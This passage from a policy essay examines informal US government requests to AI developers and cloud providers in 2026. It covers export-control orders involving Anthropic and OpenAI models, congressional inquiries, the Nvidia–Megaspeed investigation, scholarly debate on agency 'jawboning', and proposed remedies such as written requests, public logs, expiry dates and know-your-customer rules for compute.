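People affected indirectly by a request have even less recourse. Legion LegalTech could sue over the restrictions on Fable 5 because a binding order had cut off its employees in Canada. A security company left out of the GPT-5.6 preview had no such order to challenge. It also had no right to an unreleased model, so it would have struggled to show that anyone had taken something from it.

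### What Congress tried to find out in 2026

Congress doesn't need standing or a final agency action to ask questions, but some of its members wanted more informal cooperation. According to MLex's *US House lawmakers urge 'federal-industry' response to AI-charged cyber threats* (2026), in mid-May, two weeks after reports that the White House opposed giving Mythos to more organisations, 35 House members from both parties urged the National Cyber Director to "expand controlled defensive access" to such tools through a voluntary framework.

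The June order to Anthropic drew more critical questions. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask for the legal basis, the technical evaluations and the criteria for restoring access, according to Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). They also asked whether Commerce had sent, or meant to send, equivalent letters to other developers. That question shows that even members of Congress can see little of the binding orders that officials send privately.

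They wanted a reply by 26 June. Lutnick partly relaxed the restrictions that day, but there appears to be no published reply to the letter.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the administration was deciding "company by company" who got the newest models, with "No law. No process. No oversight", as Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reported.

At the House budget hearing in July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that officials were increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply equally to everyone, according to S&P Global (2026).

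Congress had some leverage at that hearing because BIS wanted to raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million. But even members of the president's own party were having trouble getting BIS to act. One Republican asked why it hadn't acted on a letter that four committee chairmen had sent nine months earlier about security risks in other technologies.

The August letter from the five senators came closest to an inquiry into informal requests, because it covered GPT-5.6 as well as Anthropic. The senators addressed it to six officials, including the heads of the two White House offices that had made the GPT-5.6 request. They asked which agencies and officials actually made the decisions, and how a company could rebut the government's evidence or appeal. They requested an answer within 30 days of receipt, but as of early December none appears to be public.

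Lawmakers have a stronger right to information about export controls. In December 2025 Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded an explanation for the decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. They cited the 2018 export act, which requires Commerce to answer certain committees' senior minority members, according to Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China's military*. The following July, Warren used a statutory power to demand information on the enforcement of AI chip controls (Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute*, 2026). Some export information does reach Congress, as a congressional committee released licence data in November. Nobody appears to have a similar right to a list of the White House's calls to AI companies.

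### The Nvidia inquiries

Lawmakers pressed harder in November, after newspapers reported that US intelligence officials suspected Alice Huang, a former head of the Nvidia customer Megaspeed, of working for Chinese intelligence. She had been in a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. On 12 November, the day he resigned, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal opened an investigation. In their letter, published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), they asked Lutnick to preserve records of Nvidia's licence applications and of the department's communications with the company.

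This was itself a request. Wyden and Neal were the senior Democrats on their committees, and the minority party generally can't issue subpoenas.

The Commerce and Justice Departments said in a joint statement published on 17 November that the Megaspeed investigation began in 2024. They didn't explain why Commerce had relied on Nvidia's own "no sell" list instead of adding Megaspeed to the Entity List, the department's public trade blacklist. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) complained about this omission.

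A public listing would have made it easier to check what the restriction covered. RedState, a conservative site critical of Lutnick, quoted Chris McGuire, a China expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, as saying that Megaspeed kept buying chips after Nvidia put it on the list. He wanted to know whether the ban covered two of Megaspeed's subsidiaries. The departments' statement doesn't settle this, and Nvidia's list isn't public.

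In December four unnamed people familiar with Commerce's enforcement work told CBS News that investigations involving Nvidia chips had nearly stopped in 2025. One said that Kessler and Nvidia's chief lawyer spoke several times a day. Lutnick's spokesman called any claim that Lutnick had interfered "completely false", according to CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*. These allegations concern a company asking officials for favours rather than officials making requests of a company, but private calls are just as hard to investigate in either case.

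The pressure had some effect. CBS reports that Commerce added companies to the blacklist in November for the first time in more than a year. Jensen Huang also answered questions in Congress in December and denied knowing of any export violations.

There is no public sign of an inspector general's review of the letter to Anthropic. The Commerce Department's inspector general could conduct one, but the White House has no inspector general to look into the request to OpenAI.

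Democrats will have more power from January, when Warren becomes chair of the Senate Banking Committee and Chris Coons, who signed the August letter, takes over Foreign Relations, according to The Straits Times' *Trump's commerce chief Lutnick criticised over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation*. According to Singh's *US lawmakers step up pressure on Howard Lutnick as Nvidia row deepens*, Meeks has promised that if Congress doesn't get answers about Megaspeed this year, "Democrats will get them next year". Their committees will be able to issue subpoenas. The White House may resist by claiming executive privilege, which protects some of the president's confidential communications. Subpoenaing the companies might be easier, because they have their own copies of any emails and can't claim that privilege themselves.

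## Should governments steer by request, and under what rules?

Most legal scholars treat informal pressure as a symptom of broken lawmaking, but Tim Wu defended it in *Agency Threats* (2011). He argued that an agency may do better to threaten companies than to write rules for them when an industry is changing fast and the facts are unclear.

Wu used "threat" to mean a speech, letter or private meeting in which an agency warns that it may act if a company doesn't change its behaviour. Such threats are harder to defend than polite requests, so if he is right about threats, those requests should be acceptable too.

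### The case for acting early

Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, quotes Wu's reasoning at length to attack it. Wu argues that an agency facing a new technology can only make law or do nothing unless it uses threats. Law made early rests on guesses, tends to last, and may spend years in court. But if the agency does nothing, companies decide how the industry works without anyone speaking for the public. A threat is quick, and the agency can usually withdraw it if it proves wrong.

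One of Wu's examples is a 2004 speech in which Michael Powell, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, told internet providers to let customers use whatever applications they liked. The next year the commission investigated Madison River, a small telephone company accused of blocking internet calls. Within a month the company settled and paid $15,000. The commission didn't adopt rules with a similar effect until 2010.

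Frontier AI fits Wu's premises well. The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, and the Trump administration abandoned it that May, two days before most companies had to comply. By contrast, the limits on GPT-5.6 ended after 13 days and required no repeal.

Officials can easily withdraw a request, but nothing requires them to. By mid-July, officials were reportedly approving the partners in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's restricted programmes.

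### How a regulator gets used to asking

Wu was partly answering Lars Noah, who had criticised "administrative arm-twisting" since the 1990s. Noah uses the term for cases where an agency threatens a penalty, or withholds a benefit, to get a company to do something the agency couldn't directly order.

Noah's main example is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *The Little Agency That Could* (Noah 2008) explains that the FDA at that time generally had no power to order a company to recall a dangerous product. It asked for "voluntary" recalls instead, and companies agreed because the agency could go to court to seize their goods or issue damaging publicity. The FDA even resisted proposals to give it a general recall power, reportedly because it feared Congress would add slow procedures.

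Licensing gave the FDA still more leverage. Procter & Gamble spent over $200 million developing olestra, a fat substitute. In January 1996, days before the company's patents were due to expire, the FDA approved it for certain snacks. The agency said the company had to do further studies, or it would treat the approval as void from the start. According to Noah, this ignored the procedure Congress had set for withdrawing an approval.

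Noah's argument depends on companies being too frightened to resist. If they are, courts rarely see the agency's demands, and its power grows beyond what Congress granted. Noah cites a survey from the early 1990s in which 84% of respondents had dropped potentially legitimate complaints against the FDA for fear of retaliation. There is less evidence that the FDA actually retaliated. When a congressional committee heard five companies' complaints in 1995, one senior Democrat said a fuller review showed that the claims were premature.

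Chip sellers are in much the same position as drug companies because they keep needing licences. AI developers mostly were not in that position until June 2026, when Commerce showed Anthropic that it could require a licence for a model already on sale. Commerce lifted the requirement in return for commitments about future models. Those commitments look a lot like the olestra studies.

Noah (2021), in *Governance by the Backdoor*, objects that companies lose the procedural protections of an order even if an agency asks only for things it could have ordered. Published guidance may not bind the agency either, so companies also have to guess whether officials will follow it.

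Noah's history of the FDA also gives Wu some support. Two of the agency's major formal rulemakings took more than ten years each. The agency moved to a simpler procedure, but courts, Congress and the White House gradually made that harder to use, and the agency then moved to guidance. So if Congress makes requests harder without making formal action easier, officials may just become vaguer about what they want.

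### Can officials know enough to threaten?

Brito says Wu poses a false dilemma between making law and doing nothing. An agency that lacks facts can hold workshops and open inquiries, or start a rulemaking and drop it if the problem turns out to be small. In an emergency, it can issue a rule without the usual delay.

This is a good answer where an agency already has the legal power to act. The export-control agency BIS, for example, put its November 2026 rule into force before the public could comment. The answer is weaker for a training run by an American developer in an American data centre. An emergency rule still needs a statute behind it, and no statute plainly lets an agency cap such a run. Officials can investigate the run, but if they find that it is dangerous, a request may be their only remaining option.

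Brito's second objection is that officials who don't understand an industry well enough to write a rule for it are unlikely to understand it well enough to threaten it. Wu's best reply is that a mistaken threat does less harm than a mistaken rule. But suppose a bad rule does ten times as much harm as a bad request, and officials make ten times as many requests as rules because requests are easy. If they are wrong at the same rate, requests do as much total harm as rules.

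Brito also thinks officials will be slow to take back a threat, because backing down makes their next one less credible. And he notes that Wu can't consistently claim both that threats are useful and that companies can safely ignore them.

The objection about knowledge is somewhat weaker when inaction can do permanent damage, such as the theft of model weights, which nobody can recall. A cloud company can give a customer its chips back after a month, so officials may be right to ask it to withhold them for that long even if they are quite unsure whether a model is dangerous. They need to be much surer before making a request that would do the customer permanent harm, such as causing it to miss the only quarter in which it could have raised money.

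Brito's case study shows how hard it can be to tell whether a threat worked. A company sold Buckyballs, sets of small, powerful magnets, as a desk toy. Children swallowed some of the magnets, which can block or tear the gut. After the Consumer Product Safety Commission got involved, the company changed its labels and voluntarily recalled sets in 2010. In 2012 the commission asked shops to stop selling the magnets before any judge had ruled on them. Many did, and the company shut down that December.

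The commission later banned such magnets by a formal rule, which a federal appeals court struck down in 2016 because the commission hadn't justified it properly. The company had closed years earlier, so the judges could correct the rule but not the requests to the shops, which supports Brito's argument. But calls to poison centres about swallowed magnets then rose sharply, and in 2022 the commission issued a new rule. The officials seem to have been right about the magnets, and their requests probably spared some children surgery, but they also put a company out of business without a hearing.

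The commission had pressured the shops, which sold many other things and could manage without Buckyballs. Similarly, a cloud company can usually manage without one small developer.

### Does it matter what officials could have ordered?

In *Against Jawboning*, Bambauer objects mainly to informal pressure that officials put on internet companies to control speech. He thinks these companies are vulnerable because they stand between the government and the speaker. In his view, the legitimacy of informal regulation should depend on how tightly deeper legal limits, such as the Constitution, restrict what the government may regulate at all.

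This gives sensible results for AI. If an official asks a chip seller to hold back a shipment to a Chinese military supplier, Commerce could have ordered the same thing. Asking a cloud company to punish a developer for its chief executive's interviews is much worse, because no official may order that. A request to shrink an American training run falls in between. No statute clearly allows an official to order that, but it isn't clear that the Constitution would stop Congress from passing one.

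CELE's *Jawboning and lawboning* argues that the risk rules in the EU's Digital Services Act are so broad that officials can turn almost any demand about online content into a legal obligation. Asking whether officials had authority then achieves little, and it is more useful to ask how they use their powers and how people can contest their decisions.

American export controls may be heading the same way. If an "unacceptable risk" can justify a licence requirement for any capable model, as it did for Fable 5, then officials have some authority to back nearly any request they make of a frontier developer. Under Bambauer's principle, most of those requests would look fairly legitimate, which seems too generous when no court has tested that authority.

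### Is a phone call the only thing fast enough?

The safety argument for requests is that they are fast. Suppose government testers discover that a half-trained model can break into the control systems of power stations, and that its developer hasn't secured it. A new statute might take years and a rule months, but an official could reach the cloud company in ten minutes.

But the letter to Anthropic gave the company roughly 90 minutes. Where export law applies, officials can issue a binding order about as fast as they can make a request, so speed is no reason to prefer a request. The better reason is that a request lets the company tell officials they have misunderstood something.

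Export law doesn't obviously apply to a purely American training run. A court can grant a temporary order within a day, but only if somebody has a legal claim. This leaves a gap in the law, and forbidding an official to call a provider in a real emergency would be foolish. The gap justifies a request that lasts for days, until a judge or Congress can deal with the matter, but not months of approving customers one at a time.

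Critics reply that steering by request favours companies close to officials. Some large developers pressed for a shorter review in the June executive order and got one, while smaller AI labs complained about rules they couldn't see. A security company left out of the GPT-5.6 preview may have lost business to a competitor that got in, without learning how officials regarded it.

Critics also say informal requests drive customers abroad. A Canadian firm that lost access to Fable 5 overnight has good reason to keep a non-American model in reserve. But a binding order caused that loss, so customers probably care more about whether access is predictable than about whether the government used a request or an order. There is little evidence yet of how many customers have moved.

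### What would each remedy fix?

On his first day back in office, Trump issued executive orders promising to end federal censorship and the use of government as a weapon. Sperry (2026), in *Censorship-by-Proxy*, argues that the Trump administration instead redirected informal pressure through the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission. Each administration sees this practice more readily in the other party than in itself, so any rule meant to last will have to come from Congress.

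Congress has several options:

| Remedy | What it would fix | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| A written request on demand | It would be hard to deny who asked, or for what | An hour of an official's time, and perhaps some goodwill for the company |
| A public log, disclosed after a delay | Customers and competitors could find out and object | Some officials would hint instead of asking |
| Expiry dates | A short-term measure couldn't quietly become permanent | Officials would have to keep renewing requests in a long emergency |
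| Transparency reports by providers | The public could learn of requests that officials never recorded | Providers might annoy officials or expose a customer |
| A law against jawboning | Victims of threats could get a remedy | Officials might withhold useful warnings |
| Published is-informed letters | Competitors could see what standard BIS applies | A suspect buyer might learn that officials are watching it |

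Japan gives companies the right to have a request put in writing, but a company that demands this may look unfriendly. It would be better to require officials to do it without being asked. BIS already has to follow up some oral is-informed notices in writing within two working days. The same rule for requests would hardly slow anyone down in an emergency. The note could be five lines long, provided it stated which office was asking, what it wanted done and why, and that the company could refuse.

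A log of requests to compute providers would do more for people outside the conversation. Since 1993 an executive order has required similar disclosure from the White House office that reviews draft regulations, which must report its contacts with outsiders about them. Congressional committees could see the log immediately, and the public could see it after, say, 90 days, or later if disclosure would expose an intelligence source. A customer that lost chips would then find out in time to sue, though it would still need a legal claim.

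Expiry dates matter because a forgotten request gets expensive. In the earlier example of the 20,000 accelerators, the customer lost $36 million worth of computing time in 30 days, and would lose $216 million worth if the arrangement ran for 180 days because nobody remembered to end it. Renewals can become a formality, so each one should probably require a more senior signature than the last.

Transparency reports are the only item in the table that companies could start without Congress. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already publish figures on government demands for customer data, and they could add requests to limit or drop a customer. Small numbers would make this difficult. For secret national-security demands, US law lets companies publish only ranges, the narrowest of which is 0 to 99. If a cloud company used that format to report five requests about AI in a year, readers would learn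 almost nothing. If it published the exact number and the month, people might guess the customer, though delaying publication would help here too.

The JAWBONE Act, a bipartisan Senate bill, would use the law to address government censorship threats. Reason's *Bipartisan JAWBONE Act Targets Government Censorship Threats* (2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, has criticised both the Biden administration's pressure on social media and the Trump administration's pressure on ABC over the comedian Jimmy Kimmel. AEI's *The JAWBONE Act* supports the bill because people often can't see a private call or email, whereas they can see a censorship statute and challenge it promptly in court.

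But the bill is aimed at censorship, so it probably wouldn't help a developer that lost its chips because officials feared cyberattacks. A broader law could cover that case, but it might also make an intelligence official hesitate to warn a cloud company about a dangerous customer. As Lawfare notes, there are good reasons for and against a broad rule. Bambauer's *The Jawboning Cases End with a Bang Disguised by a Whimper* offers one way to narrow it, which is to have courts look at the threat, the official's authority to make it and the official's power to carry it out. A warning without a threat should easily pass that test.

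Reid (2026), in *Jawbreaking and Counterboning*, doubts that suing officials works well even when their threats are flagrant and public. He would legally require companies that carry speech to refuse unlawful demands. This would be awkward for a cloud company, which would have to decide within hours whether a call was unlawful. Most requests about chips are lawful, so the duty would be useful mainly against messages like the earlier invented one about a chief executive's interviews.

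Publishing is-informed letters would help companies work out what officials can do to them if they refuse a request, though it wouldn't cover the requests themselves, because the letters are orders. Listed companies such as Nvidia often have to tell investors about a letter anyway, so the public would learn most about letters to private companies. BIS could publish the letters after a delay, with the buyers' names removed.

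Of these, written confirmation and expiry dates look most worth adopting, because they impose very little burden even if most requests turn out to be harmless. The log would probably achieve more, so officials would resist it more.

### Could formal rules replace the calls?

Officials often want to know who is renting large numbers of chips, and they could require cloud companies to find out. Banks have worked under "know your customer" rules for decades, and in October 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed similar duties for compute providers in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. The government would set a threshold of computing power high enough to exclude ordinary customers and would adjust it over time. Providers would check the identity of customers above the threshold, keep records and report high-risk cases.

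The government was already working on a narrower version. On 19 January 2021, the day before he first left office, Trump had signed an executive order on foreign hackers who rent American servers. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added foreign customers who train large models. Commerce finally published a draft rule on 29 January 2024. It would have done the following:

- American cloud companies, and foreign firms reselling their services, would have to verify the identity of foreign customers and of the people who ultimately owned the accounts.
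- They would have to report to Commerce when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks.
- Commerce could restrict or ban accounts for particular foreign customers, or for customers in particular countries, after making formal findings.

The comment period closed on 29 April 2024, and Biden left office without issuing a final rule. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back but did not revoke his own 2021 order. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no final rule.

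The draft rule had advantages over a phone call as a way to deal with foreign customers. Every American provider would have faced the same duties, and the public could read and criticise them before they took effect. The power to ban accounts would have given officials a formal way to get a foreign customer dropped. But the rule did not cover training runs by American companies. It would also have given honest foreign customers a reason to rent from a non-American cloud that asked fewer questions, so the complaint that informal requests drive business abroad applies to formal rules as well.

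The draft rule's history is also fairly good evidence for Wu's view. The draft came three years after Trump's order, and almost three more years have passed without a final rule. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the leading model for much of the time the draft was being written.

The Remote Access Security Act would address a different gap by amending the 2018 export-control act so that Commerce could require licences when foreigners use controlled chips over the internet, without any chip crossing a border. The House passed the bill 369–22 in January 2026, but the Senate has not passed it. The bill will expire if the Senate does not act before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. BIS's November rule now covers some of the same remote use under the existing law, so the bill's main value would be to settle whether BIS has the authority to do that.

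Giving BIS a clear power over cloud services wouldn't necessarily reduce informal requests. *Ruling by bullying*, an article on threats of regulation, describes such threats as drawing on the state's regulatory power with the aim of keeping that power unused. Once BIS has the new power, every cloud company with foreign customers will take its requests on other matters more seriously. Congress should therefore attach rules on informal requests to any new power of this kind, or both regulation and informal requests may increase.

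### A request that should have been in writing

The shutdown of Fable 5 is the best candidate for a case that a remedy would have changed. David Sacks said Anthropic had first refused a request to fix a flaw in the model or withdraw it, while Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding.

If officials had been required to confirm the request in writing, with a description of the flaw, a deadline and the name of the office making it, there would have been much less to misunderstand. Anthropic could evidently deal with the flaw, because it had a working filter by the end of June. It might have agreed to restrict the riskiest uses while it built the filter, and officials might have accepted that.

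If Sacks is right and Anthropic knowingly refused, the order would probably have followed anyway. A log opened after 90 days would have come too late to help, and an expiry date on the request wouldn't have limited the order. But if the request had been in writing, the four House members who asked Commerce to explain itself could at least have asked for it.
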